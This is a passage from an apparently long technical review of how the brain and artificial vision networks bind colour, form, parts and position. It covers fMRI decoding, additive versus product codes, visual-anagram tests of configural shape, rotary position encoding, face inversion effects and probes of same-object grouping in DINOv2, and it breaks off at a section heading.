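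Classifiers could decode both colour and form from nearly every region examined, including regions that earlier work had defined by their preference for one or the other. The exception was a colour-preferring region in the middle of the ventral pathway, where they could not decode form. In every region that carried form, classifiers trained on form in one colour also worked in the other colour. The same was true of colour across forms.

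Transfer can succeed even when the two attributes interact, so Taylor and Xu added a more direct test. They subtracted the response to red counterclockwise spirals from the response to red clockwise ones, and did the same for green. Without an interaction, the two differences are the same apart from noise, so a classifier should do no better than chance at identifying which colour a difference came from.

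Another of their tests nearly performs the addition in the worked example. In some blocks a red clockwise spiral alternated every second with a green counterclockwise one, and in others the colors were swapped. Blood flow responds so slowly that the scanner recorded roughly the sum of the two responses. A region with a purely additive code should respond identically to both kinds of block.

For the spirals, V1 and V2 showed signs of an interaction on all of these tests, and V3 showed them when the pairings were swapped, although some results only approached statistical significance. For the curvy and spiky patterns, and in the higher regions generally, there were only scattered hints of an interaction. The researchers conclude that the ventral pathway codes colour and form largely independently, with some joint coding of colour and orientation in early visual areas.

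The evidence for independence is indirect because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. If some respond more to red clockwise spirals than the sum predicts and their neighbours respond less, the two effects can cancel. The signs of joint coding are also somewhat fragile. An earlier experiment with the same spirals had found that activity in each region from V1 to V4 distinguished the swapped pairings. When Taylor and Xu copied its way of normalising the data, they found the effect clearly in V2 and V3 but not in V4, and when they included all sufficiently active voxels instead of the top 300, the effect disappeared from every region. Still, the scans rule out fairly well a strong, widespread code for colour-form combinations that would be visible at the scale of voxels.

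### Colour and form in convolutional networks

Artificial networks allow far larger experiments. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, gave five networks trained to classify photographs 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation. For each object, they correlated a network's activations for every pair of colours, which gave 66 measures of how similar its responses to the colours were. They then compared these 66 numbers between objects, such as a hat and a necklace, to see how well they matched.

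The match was close in the early layers of all five networks but declined from the middle layers onwards. By the penultimate layer, the relations among the colours depended considerably on the object. The same decline appeared with plain silhouettes, which have no internal texture, and with simple tilted bars, so differences in object category or in the area covered cannot be the whole explanation.

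Learned associations between objects and colours, such as bananas with yellow, don't seem to explain the decline. A network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which breaks such associations, showed at least as steep a decline. The decline was much smaller in 200 untrained networks with random weights, so training did matter. It isn't a side effect of colour fading from the later layers, since the untrained networks responded least to colour yet kept its structure most constant across objects.

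Unlike the interaction share, this measure shows whether the colours keep the same arrangement from one object to another, which they could do even if each object had its own set of units for colour. In the first layer, for instance, recolouring a hat changes the activations where the hat is, and recolouring a necklace changes them where the necklace is, so the arrangement of the colours can match even though the shifts in activation differ. The drop in later layers is therefore good evidence of joint coding, but the high scores in early layers don't establish an additive code there.

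At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Taylor and Xu also reported that, in both the networks and the brain, colour information grows relative to orientation and shrinks relative to curvature along the hierarchy. The contrast between joint codes in the networks and mostly independent ones in the brain is suggestive, but the studies used different stimuli and measures. The network study used natural objects and examined the arrangement of colours, while the brain study used artificial patterns and examined the additivity of voxel responses. The network study also presented only one object at a time, so it leaves open whether the joint coding in late layers would keep two objects' colours apart.

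### Angles between subspaces

In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues proposed a binding score based on the angles between the subspaces a network uses for different concepts. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent within the space of possible activations. They checked the score with linear and non-linear probes, and built pairs of images that contain the same features combined differently.

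*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) computes such an angle for two quantities in pictures. For each value of one quantity, the researchers averaged a network's activations over all values of the other, then found the few directions along which the averages varied most. In most cases one or two directions captured over 90% of this variation. If the columns of $V_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions for one quantity, and the columns of $V_2$ are the same for the other, the largest singular value of $V_1^\top V_2$ is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, uses the average of all the singular values instead. An average of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means that they coincide or that one contains the other.

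A small angle between the colour and shape subspaces shows that changing the colour moves the activations partly in the same direction as changing the shape, which can make the two harder to read separately. A right angle is harder to interpret, because both codes in the worked example produce one. The code that writes colour and shape side by side gives perpendicular subspaces, but so does the outer-product code after averaging. Averaging over shapes removes the interaction between colour and shape, which is what distinguishes the two codes. Angles between averaged subspaces therefore cannot test for binding on their own, although angles between subspaces built from particular combinations might.

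Other geometric summaries have a similar weakness. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that, across different types of vision networks, how evenly a network's vectors spread in all directions does not correlate strongly with binding. A measure that included how the output responds to changes in the input predicted binding much better.

### Combinations the network has never seen

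A separable code has a practical advantage that dedicated patterns lack, which is that it extends to new combinations. Suppose a network has an additive code and an experimenter has seen its responses to a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. The response to a blue square follows:

$$h(\text{blue, square})=h(\text{red, square})-h(\text{red, circle})+h(\text{blue, circle}).$$

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proved a general version of this. If the code is perfectly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs to see each value in only two combinations to classify all the others correctly. With eight colours and eight shapes, 16 combinations would be enough to get the other 48 right.

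Networks do not learn such a code easily. Uselis and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures of single objects with three values per attribute, leaving out one combination for each value. The network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen. Its accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply for some attributes, by about 78% for handwritten digits in new colours, and hardly at all for others. In a setting with even fewer combinations, training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped.

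Training on a greater variety of combinations did help. When training included less than about 10% of the possible combinations, even a probe trained on the full range of combinations could not reliably read the attributes from the network. Between about 25% and 75%, such a probe read both attributes perfectly, but the code was not yet additive, and the network's own accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above 75%, the additive part of the code explained over 80% of the variance, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% for most datasets.

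Uselis, Dittadi and Oh later argued, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), that an additive code is necessary as well as helpful. They require that a linear classifier trained on any permitted selection of combinations gets every combination right, and that its confidence in each answer does not depend on which selection it was trained on. They prove that, for attributes with two values and a standard training method, a code that meets these requirements must be a sum of one vector per attribute, and the directions for different attributes must be perpendicular. Such a code can be very compact. For single objects, linear classifiers need at least one dimension per attribute, however many values each attribute has.

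The researchers describe the strict requirement of identical confidence as an idealisation, and real networks meet the conditions only partly. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, the additive part explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different attributes had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 is perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more additive codes were more accurate on combinations missing from a probe's training data. These percentages exclude the parts of the activations that the attribute probes don't use, so they give little information about interactions elsewhere in the representation. The researchers also note that describing an image as one list of attributes doesn't capture which attributes belong to which object.

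Additive codes generalise to new combinations but collide when several objects share one vector. A separate pattern for every combination avoids collisions, but the network has to learn each one individually. Multiplying the attribute vectors can avoid both problems. The outer product for a blue triangle can be computed from the vectors for blue and triangle, so a network that computes products can have a distinct pattern for a blue triangle without ever having seen one.

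Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found evidence that networks can learn something of this kind. They trained small transformers to encode symbolic descriptions of scenes with up to two objects, each scene as a single vector of 512 numbers, and tested them on scenes made entirely of unfamiliar objects. With 400 possible objects, the networks needed training on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training increased from 30% to 40%.

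To see what form the successful codes took, the researchers tried to predict the scene vectors from the attributes alone. For two objects with colours $c_1, c_2$ and shapes $s_1, s_2$, one of their formulas was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{c_i}+u_{s_i}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{2} v_{i,c_i}\odot v_{i,s_i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first sum alone is a bag of features. It predicted which attributes were present but failed to predict which objects were, and adding the products largely repaired this. A variant that multiplied all four attribute vectors together did better still. It relies on the vectors $v$ being different for the first and the second object, since otherwise the product would be the same for both pairings. Keeping objects in separate places thus still matters in a code that multiplies.

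CLIP is a less clear-cut case. For pictures with two objects, Uselis and colleagues could explain up to 71% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors by adding an average vector for each attribute, and up to 84% by adding an average vector for each object. The additional variance is small, but it contains useful information about whole objects. After they subtracted the attribute averages, the accuracy of newly trained linear probes fell from 94% to 5% for attributes, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Some of the information about whole objects is present without training, because in an untrained version of the network the object probes scored 71% before the subtraction and 66% after it.

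CLIP's image vectors therefore contain an interaction, but it does not seem to follow a simple rule. In CLIP and DINOv2, the product formula that best fitted the small transformers predicted which attributes were present but almost never which objects were. More flexible predictors were trained to produce the image vectors from lists of attributes. Once trained on more than 30% of the possible objects, they got the attributes of unfamiliar objects right over 80% of the time, but they never identified more than 20% of the objects. There may be a rule that these predictors cannot learn, though decision-tree methods produced a similar pattern. If there is none, CLIP comes closer to storing the pairings it was trained on than to computing new ones.

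## From local parts to global shape

Shape, unlike colour, depends on an object's parts and how they fit together, but a network might still name the object correctly from the parts alone. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed how well this can work with BagNet, a network that scores each small window of an image separately and averages the scores, so a window's position doesn't matter. Doshi and colleagues report that BagNet names 41.38% of ImageNet photographs correctly with windows of 9 pixels, 55.08% with 17 pixels and 61.28% with 33 pixels. Guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories would succeed 0.1% of the time.

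BagNet's accuracy shows that ImageNet photographs often contain enough local detail to identify the object, so training on them does not force a network to learn overall shape. Networks that can combine distant parts of an image may still do so.

### Texture against shape

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and ordinary networks on pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, typically chooses the texture on 70 to 80% of trials. The proportion of shape answers, called *shape bias*, became a standard measure, and researchers looked for ways to raise it. Geirhos and colleagues raised it with stylised training, in which the network learns from photographs repainted so that texture no longer predicts the category.

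Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so it can rise without the network recognising more shapes. Suppose a network names the shape on 30 of 100 such pictures and the texture on the other 70. Its shape bias is 30%. Further training then damages its recognition of textures, so that it names the texture on only 10 pictures and something unrelated on 60. It still names the shape on 30, but only 40 answers now match either cue, so its shape bias is 75%.

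Doshi and colleagues use a corrected version. If $S$ is the number of shape answers, $T$ the number of texture answers and $N$ the number of pictures, the corrected bias is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+T}}\times\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}.$$

In the example it rises from 0.30 to 0.47, so the correction only partly solves the problem. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the objects' shapes were unchanged. The increase was about as large as that from stylised training. They also traced which parts of a picture drove the answers of a stylised ResNet-50, and these were often still small, richly textured fragments.

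A network could recognise every shape in these pictures without using the arrangement of the parts. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) point out in *Learning Object Focused Attention* that a pair of ears can be enough to identify a rabbit. The ears are a shape cue rather than a texture cue, but they are still a local feature.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried to separate local shape from overall shape in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They cut silhouettes of objects along the horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. These "Frankenstein" silhouettes keep most of the local outline but have the wrong overall shape. Baker and Elder concluded that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to overall shape. Doshi and colleagues point out weaknesses in the test. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes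 nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in how the parts fit together.

### The visual-anagram test

Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to make their anagrams, in which the same pieces form two different animals. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step to match a text prompt. At each step, the model calculates how to make the picture look more like one animal, for example a wolf. It also rearranges the picture's sixteen squares, calculates how to make the rearranged version look more like another animal, for example an elephant, and puts the squares back in their original order. It then applies both changes together. Every prompt specifies a painting in a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so texture gives little help in identifying the animals.

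The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals. The network scores each picture on the ImageNet categories that belong to each animal (seven for wolves, three for elephants), and the animal with the highest score counts as the network's answer. The *Configural Shape Score* is the proportion of pairs in which both answers are correct.

Random guessing scores $1/9\times1/9$, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement entirely would score zero, even if it named half of all the pictures correctly, because it would give the same answer to both pictures of a pair.

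| Network | Training | Score | Pairs correct, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | category labels | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | category labels | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | category labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | category labels | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | self-supervised | 61.11% | 44 |
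| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images and text | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images and text | 77.78% | 56 |

The experimenters also tested people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose among nine animal icons. The best networks came close to the human score, but because the viewing time was so short, this does not show that they would match people with more time to look.

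Each of the 72 pairs is worth 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between networks mean little. The large differences are more reliable. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 networks, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

Stylised training, training on adversarially altered images, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all increased shape bias substantially but improved the anagram score modestly or not at all. Across all the networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with resistance to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with relying on the object rather than its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32.

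The researchers acknowledge that their diffusion model may produce only some of the ways parts can form a whole, and that the black paint may be unlike anything in a network's training. They answer the second concern by noting that even low-scoring networks can recognise single anagram pictures. This is consistent with a score of 23.6%, which would mean the network recognised about 49% of single pictures if its successes on the two pictures of a pair were independent. The test also covers only whole animals, so it does not measure whether a network can represent an object's parts and recombine them.

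The experimenters also did not get every network's answers in the same way. For DINOv2, they used a classifier that others had trained on its activations, and for SigLIP, they compared each picture's vector with vectors for category descriptions. A low score could therefore result from a poor readout or a poor representation of shape.

### Could the seams give the answer away?

Rearranging the pieces changes the image along the seams where they meet. An ear might continue smoothly across a seam in one picture and stop abruptly in the other. A network could then tell the pictures apart by small features along the seams, without relating distant parts. Doshi and colleagues call this strategy "border hacking".

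Their main evidence against it is that BagNet scores near chance, although its windows can span the seams. This rules out very small seam features fairly well. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide and BagNet's largest window is 33, so no window covers more than a fraction of two neighbouring pieces. A network that recognised somewhat larger fragments, such as a complete head spread over two pieces, might do much better without representing the whole animal.

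The layout of the test provides some further evidence. The experimenters crop each picture to its central 224 pixels, which puts the seams at pixels 48, 112 and 176. These are all multiples of 16, so in a transformer with 16-pixel patches, such as the SigLIP network in the table, no patch lies across a seam. That network can detect a seam only by relating patches through attention. Comparing neighbouring patches might still be enough, so the distance over which patches exchange information matters.

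### Exchange between distant patches

To measure this range, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Under one mask, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counting steps horizontally and vertically. The opposite mask blocked only these nearby patches. The summary token could always attend to everything. The researchers applied a mask to one layer at a time and recorded how much the summary token and the anagram score changed.

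Keeping only near patches changed the summary token considerably and lowered the score. The effect was greatest in the middle layers and smaller in the early and late layers. Blocking the near patches had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16, which scores poorly on the anagrams, depended less on distant patches.

However, the two masks remove very different amounts of input. At most 13 patches, including the patch itself, lie within two steps, so the near-only mask removes at least 243 of 256 patches, while the opposite mask removes at most 13. Some of the damage may therefore come from how much input is lost rather than how far away it is. A control that left each patch 13 random others, at any distance, would help to settle this. Doshi and colleagues describe long-range attention as both necessary and sufficient, but the claim of sufficiency holds only for the masked layer, because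 patches could still exchange information with their neighbours in all the other layers.

The result does weaken the border objection. Two steps in every direction span five patches, or 70 pixels, which is slightly more than the width of one piece. Patches beside a seam could therefore still attend across it, but the network lost much of its ability to solve the anagrams.

In a stricter experiment, the researchers kept only nearby patches in every layer before a chosen point, or in every layer after it. They did this in four sizes of DINOv2 and measured how much the final summary token changed. In all four, the largest changes came from the middle layers, and later layers could not make up for the loss.

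ResNet-50 has no attention to mask, so the researchers also compared the vectors that networks produce for pairs of pictures that showed different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, or the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar, even though they showed different animals. Just past the midpoint, two wolves made from different pieces became more alike than a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces. In the later layers, the two wolves were also more alike than a wolf and an elephant made from the *same* pieces, and by the end shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most in every layer.

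Across networks, the anagram score correlated at 0.80 with how strongly the animal category affected the last layer, and at −0.70 with the influence of shared pieces. These correlations are partly unavoidable, since a network that classifies both pictures correctly must represent their categories by the time it produces its output. The correlations among the DINOv2 networks are more informative because those networks learned without labels, and they were even stronger, at 0.94 and −0.86.

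Studies of other models also find that the change from parts to wholes happens in the second half of the network, though not always at the same depth. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) examined LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, by translating its vision transformer's patch tokens into words. Words for common local features became more frequent up to the middle layers, then names of whole objects gradually replaced them.

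Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, studied a Gestalt preference for convex shapes in BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in missing image patches. They hid part of a dart, a shape with an inward notch, so that the visible edges fitted either a notch or a convex outline. BEiT reliably filled in the convex outline. Its activations stayed ambiguous through the early and middle layers, then shifted abruptly to the convex outline in the later ones. However, the researchers read the intermediate layers by translating them into the model's output code. If an earlier layer holds the decision in another form, this method could make the decision appear to occur later than it does.

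### Keeping track of where the parts are

A transformer needs information about position to solve an anagram, because attention by itself treats the patches as an unordered collection. With 16-pixel patches and no position signal, the network would receive the same collection for both pictures of a pair, apart from a thin strip that cropping removes at the edges. Its summary token would be almost the same for both.

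Instead of adding position vectors to the patch tokens, as the standard ViT-B/16 does, *rotary* encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position. Along one axis, with $R_i$ as the rotation for position $i$,

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)=q_i\cdot(R_{j-i}k_j),$$

so the match between two patches depends on how far apart they are and in which direction, rather than on where each one is in the picture. A head can then apply a rule such as "attend to the patch two steps to the left" equally well anywhere in the image.

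This change seems to make a large difference. In the anagram study, the standard supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.61%, a version with another kind of relative encoding scored 38.89%, and four versions with rotary encoding scored between 48.61% and 52.77%. The four rotary versions differ by at most three pairs, so there is no reason to prefer one. If the networks were otherwise trained similarly, changing the position code alone more than doubled the score, even though they learned only from category labels.

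*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) found that the two codes also work differently inside the network. With added position vectors, the patch tokens carry position as explicit features. With rotary encoding, the network constructs position within attention and can rebuild the information when experimenters withhold it. Swapping the explicit features between patches lowered accuracy on ordinary classification by 24 to 31 percentage points, so position matters for ordinary photographs too. Some of that drop, though, may come from combinations of content and position that never occurred in training.

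*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), from researchers at Harvard, follows position through the layers of two transformers, DINOv2-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16. It splits the token for image $x$ at position $p$ into three parts:

$$f_p(x)=m+b_p+r_p(x).$$

Here $m$ is the average over all images and positions, $b_p$ is the average token at position $p$ minus $m$, and $r_p(x)$ is the remainder, which the researchers treat as content. They estimated these parts from 5,000 ImageNet images.

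In DINOv2, the position parts $b_p$ formed a roughly flat sheet in every layer, and neighbouring patches in the image stayed neighbours on the sheet. In the supervised network, the sheet had collapsed to nearly a line by the fifth layer. Linear probes also predicted a patch's position more accurately from the middle layers of DINOv2 than from those of the supervised network, but accuracy fell to about 20% in the last layers of both. The content part changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2 but stayed much the same in the supervised network. The researchers interpret this as the difference between placing an eye in the context of a face and only refining a representation of the eye.

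They believe that DINOv2 does better with overall shape because it combines a stable map of positions with content that incorporates its surroundings. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the same account in *When Models See Wholes*, at the Vision Sciences Society in May. The explanation is plausible, but the masking experiments support only the part about context. No one has flattened the sheet in DINOv2 to see whether the model's anagram score falls. The comparison also covers only two networks, which differ in training data and patch size as well as in training method.

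The split between position and content is imperfect. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so the average token at a position includes typical content as well as location. Linear probes trained to read position from the content part did no better than chance, but subtracting the average at every position almost guarantees this result, because it leaves all positions with the same average. A probe that used products of activations might still recover position, just as quadratic probes find binding information that linear ones miss.

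*Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, though it measures resistance to disrupted images rather than shape recognition. Transformers without any position code still developed some spatial structure, but it followed the content of the patches and collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the tokens. Networks with a stable frame of positions resisted disruption better, and having such a frame mattered more than the kind of position code. The researchers describe this as a strong relationship rather than an isolated cause.

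### Training that rewards arrangement

Doshi and colleagues attribute high anagram scores mainly to the training objective. DINOv2 has to match small crops to larger views, so it helps to infer the whole from a part. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since captions usually describe a whole scene. A masked autoencoder only has to fill in missing pixels, which the researchers consider insufficient by itself to produce the middle-layer switch from pieces to categories. The rotary networks complicate this account because they scored above 50% when trained on ordinary labels. An objective may reward a network for relating distant parts, while the position code determines how easily it can do so.

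Experiments that change how networks are trained give direct evidence that networks learn arrangement when it helps with the task. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* (2025), Hojin Jang, Pawan Sinha and Xavier Boix trained networks on figures composed of letters, which could be identified by either their local features or their arrangement. Networks that learned from the arrangement were better at recognizing rotated and rescaled figures. When both cues were available, networks relied mainly on the arrangement, and sensitivity to it emerged in later layers. Doshi and colleagues say of such studies in general that special training on artificial pictures tests what a network *can* learn, which may differ from what it learns from ordinary photographs.

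Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained a normal convolutional network alongside a BagNet and penalised it for representing the same things as the BagNet. The images were handwritten digits, each in a colour that also identified the digit. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the BagNet's accuracy fell to chance, 10%, while the other network still identified 42.6% of the digits. When they left only the colour, the BagNet scored 80.17% and the other network 21.67%. The penalty evidently pushed the two networks towards different cues. But the second network still misidentified more than half of the digits when the colours were shuffled, and a network can recognise a digit by its strokes without using its overall shape.

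Trivedy and colleagues changed attention directly by penalising a transformer during training whenever patches on an object attended to patches outside that object's class. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, only about a fifth of the possible connections between patches satisfy this rule. The researchers report that the resulting networks were more accurate, were less affected by changed backgrounds and represented overall shape better in tests with shuffled patches. However, the training used outlines of every object, which DINOv2 and SigLIP do not receive, so some of the benefit may come from the outlines rather than the pattern of attention.

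### Faces

Much of the evidence for configural processing in people comes from faces. Turning a picture upside down makes a face much harder to recognise, but usually affects other objects less. This *inversion effect* suggests that people rely on the arrangement of the parts in an upright face, since an inverted face has the same parts.

In the *composite effect*, two identical top halves of a face look like different people when joined to different bottom halves. Sliding the halves out of line makes it easier to see that the tops match. The *Thatcher effect* was first shown with a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down in an upright face makes the face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole picture is upside down.

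These effects may not require an elaborate comparison of parts. Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, reproduced the composite and inversion effects in a computational model by varying a single factor, tuning size, which is roughly how much of a face a unit's preferred pattern covers. A unit tuned to most of a face will change its response to the top half when the bottom half changes, and an inverted face will match its preferred pattern poorly. The model also reproduced the whole-part effect, in which people recognise a feature such as a nose better within its face than alone. *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry of monkey face patches* (2015) reported composite and inversion effects in the identity-coding layer of another purpose-built model.

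Networks that learn from photographs seem to acquire the inversion effect when they have to tell people apart. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (2023), Katharina Dobs and colleagues found the effect in networks trained to identify faces but not in networks trained on objects, even when the object networks had also learned to detect faces. A network trained to distinguish car models showed an inversion effect for cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces than upright ones. The effect thus appears to depend on learning fine distinctions in one orientation rather than on anything peculiar to faces.

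In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) confirmed an inversion effect in all four face-trained networks and found none in three networks without face training. To test for the effect, they averaged a network's vectors for upright pictures of each person and measured how far new upright and inverted pictures lay from that average.

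*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports the opposite for networks first trained on objects. They were less accurate with inverted faces, although none of the test faces had appeared in their training, and only one was also less accurate with inverted objects. The effects were slightly smaller than in people. The two findings may be compatible because the 2024 study tested whether networks could tell faces from objects, whereas Saha and colleagues tested whether they could tell one person from another. A network whose training images showed heads mostly upright could have trouble recognising an inverted face *as* a face, even if it does not use the arrangement of facial features to identify people.

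The evidence on the Thatcher effect is less settled. Georgin Jacob and colleagues reported it in 2021 in networks trained to recognise objects, so face training may not be necessary. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, cites evidence of a similar effect in face-trained networks, but notes that the experimenters did not test other kinds of object. The collection therefore includes words with some letters turned upside down as well as altered faces. If a network responds to both in the same way, its response to the faces is probably not specific to faces.

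An inversion effect shows that orientation matters to a network, but not how the parts of a face interact. Saha and colleagues investigated this interaction in transformers by altering only the nose in a picture. The change could shift the network's representation of who the person is directly, through the patches that contain the nose, or indirectly, by changing the tokens for the eyes, mouth and other parts, whose pixels stayed the same. Because each patch has its own token, the researchers could measure the indirect route by itself. That route was enough to shift the represented identity in networks trained on faces, but not in networks trained on objects.

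The indirect effect was far weaker when the face was upside down, which connects it to the inversion effect. This is better evidence of configural processing than a drop in accuracy, because it shows that the code for one part changes with another part, and that this change depends on the face's orientation. But the evidence comes from a small set of networks, and Saha and colleagues leave testing the same mechanism on the composite and Thatcher effects to later work.

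## Which image patches belong to the same object

A network must relate distant patches to solve a visual anagram, but each anagram shows only one animal. When an image contains several objects, the network must also distinguish the patches of one object from those of another, even if the objects look alike. Li and colleagues measured this ability by testing whether probes can detect that two patches belong to the same object, a relation they call *IsSameObject*.

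### Four ways to read the relation

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. DINOv2-Large divides each picture into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches. For each layer, the researchers repeatedly drew 64 patches at random from each picture and trained probes on pairs of these patches. Below, $x$ and $y$ are the two tokens, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

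The linear probe only adds up a score for each patch:

$$\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b).$$

The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies the two tokens entry by entry and gives each product its own weight:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k+b\Big).$$

It should do well if particular entries of the token are reserved for marking objects. The full quadratic probe can also multiply any entry of one token by any entry of the other:

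$$\sigma(x^\top W y+b),\qquad W=W_1^\top W_2.$$

Here $W_1$ reduces a token to a much shorter vector, and $W_2$ is the same matrix with the signs of some rows flipped. Suppose no signs are flipped, and both matrices turn every patch of one deer into (2, 0) and every patch of another into (0, 2). Two patches of the same deer have a dot product of 4, and patches of different deer have a dot product of 0. With $b=-2$, the probe gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the patches belong to the same object.

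The remaining type, the pointwise probe, classifies each patch before comparing them. It computes the probabilities $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ that the two patches belong to category $c$, and its score is

$$\sum_c p(c)\,q(c),$$

the probability that the two classifications agree. In one version the categories are kinds of object, such as car or chair. In the other they are the individual objects in the picture.

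The full quadratic probe has the same form as the comparison inside attention. If a layer computes queries and keys with matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the match between two tokens is

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)=x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,y.$$

So if a quadratic probe can detect the relation, an attention layer with suitable weights could detect it too and make each patch attend to the other patches of its object. A linear relation between the two tokens would be much less useful for this.

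From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the information is spread over many entries of the token. It also beat the classifier for kinds of object, which suggests that the network does more than recognise that two patches are both "car". A probe that used the next layer's own query and key matrices, with only the constant $b$ trained, was less accurate. So information about whether two patches belong to the same object is available to attention, but the attention layers are not simply computing it.

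### Differences between networks

Most pairs of patches in these photographs come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Applying a single threshold to the distance between patch embeddings raises accuracy to 77.16%.

| Network | Training | Highest accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | self-supervised | 86.7% | 1.00 |
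| DINOv2-Base | self-supervised | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | self-supervised | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | self-supervised | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| ViT-L | category labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | images and text | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | self-supervised | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The probe on DINOv2-Large makes about 64% fewer errors than a baseline that always answers "different", and the probe on the masked autoencoder makes about 14% fewer. All the ViT-L networks have a similar design, so the design alone does not produce strong grouping.

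The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CLIP. To give every network the same grid of patches, the researchers enlarged the pictures and, for CLIP, cut them into 224-pixel crops, its normal input size, while DINOv2 received each picture whole. A CLIP token could therefore draw on only the part of an object inside its crop, which may account for some of the seven-point gap.

### Distance, size and class

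The accuracy also depends heavily on which patches one compares. Singal described the decline with distance by a curve,

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two patches of one object, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and $c$ is the level at which it settles. For an early layer of DINOv3-Large on the COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 patches.

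Probes were least accurate on large objects. They correctly grouped 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. Object size made little difference among pairs the same distance apart, so the main reason seems to be that large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart.

Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, but resemblance doesn't explain everything. The probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and this gap remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance or for size. A classifier that used only token similarity had a smaller gap, 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The signal the probes use therefore reflects both whether two patches belong to the same object and whether they belong to the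 same kind of object.

### Identical red cars

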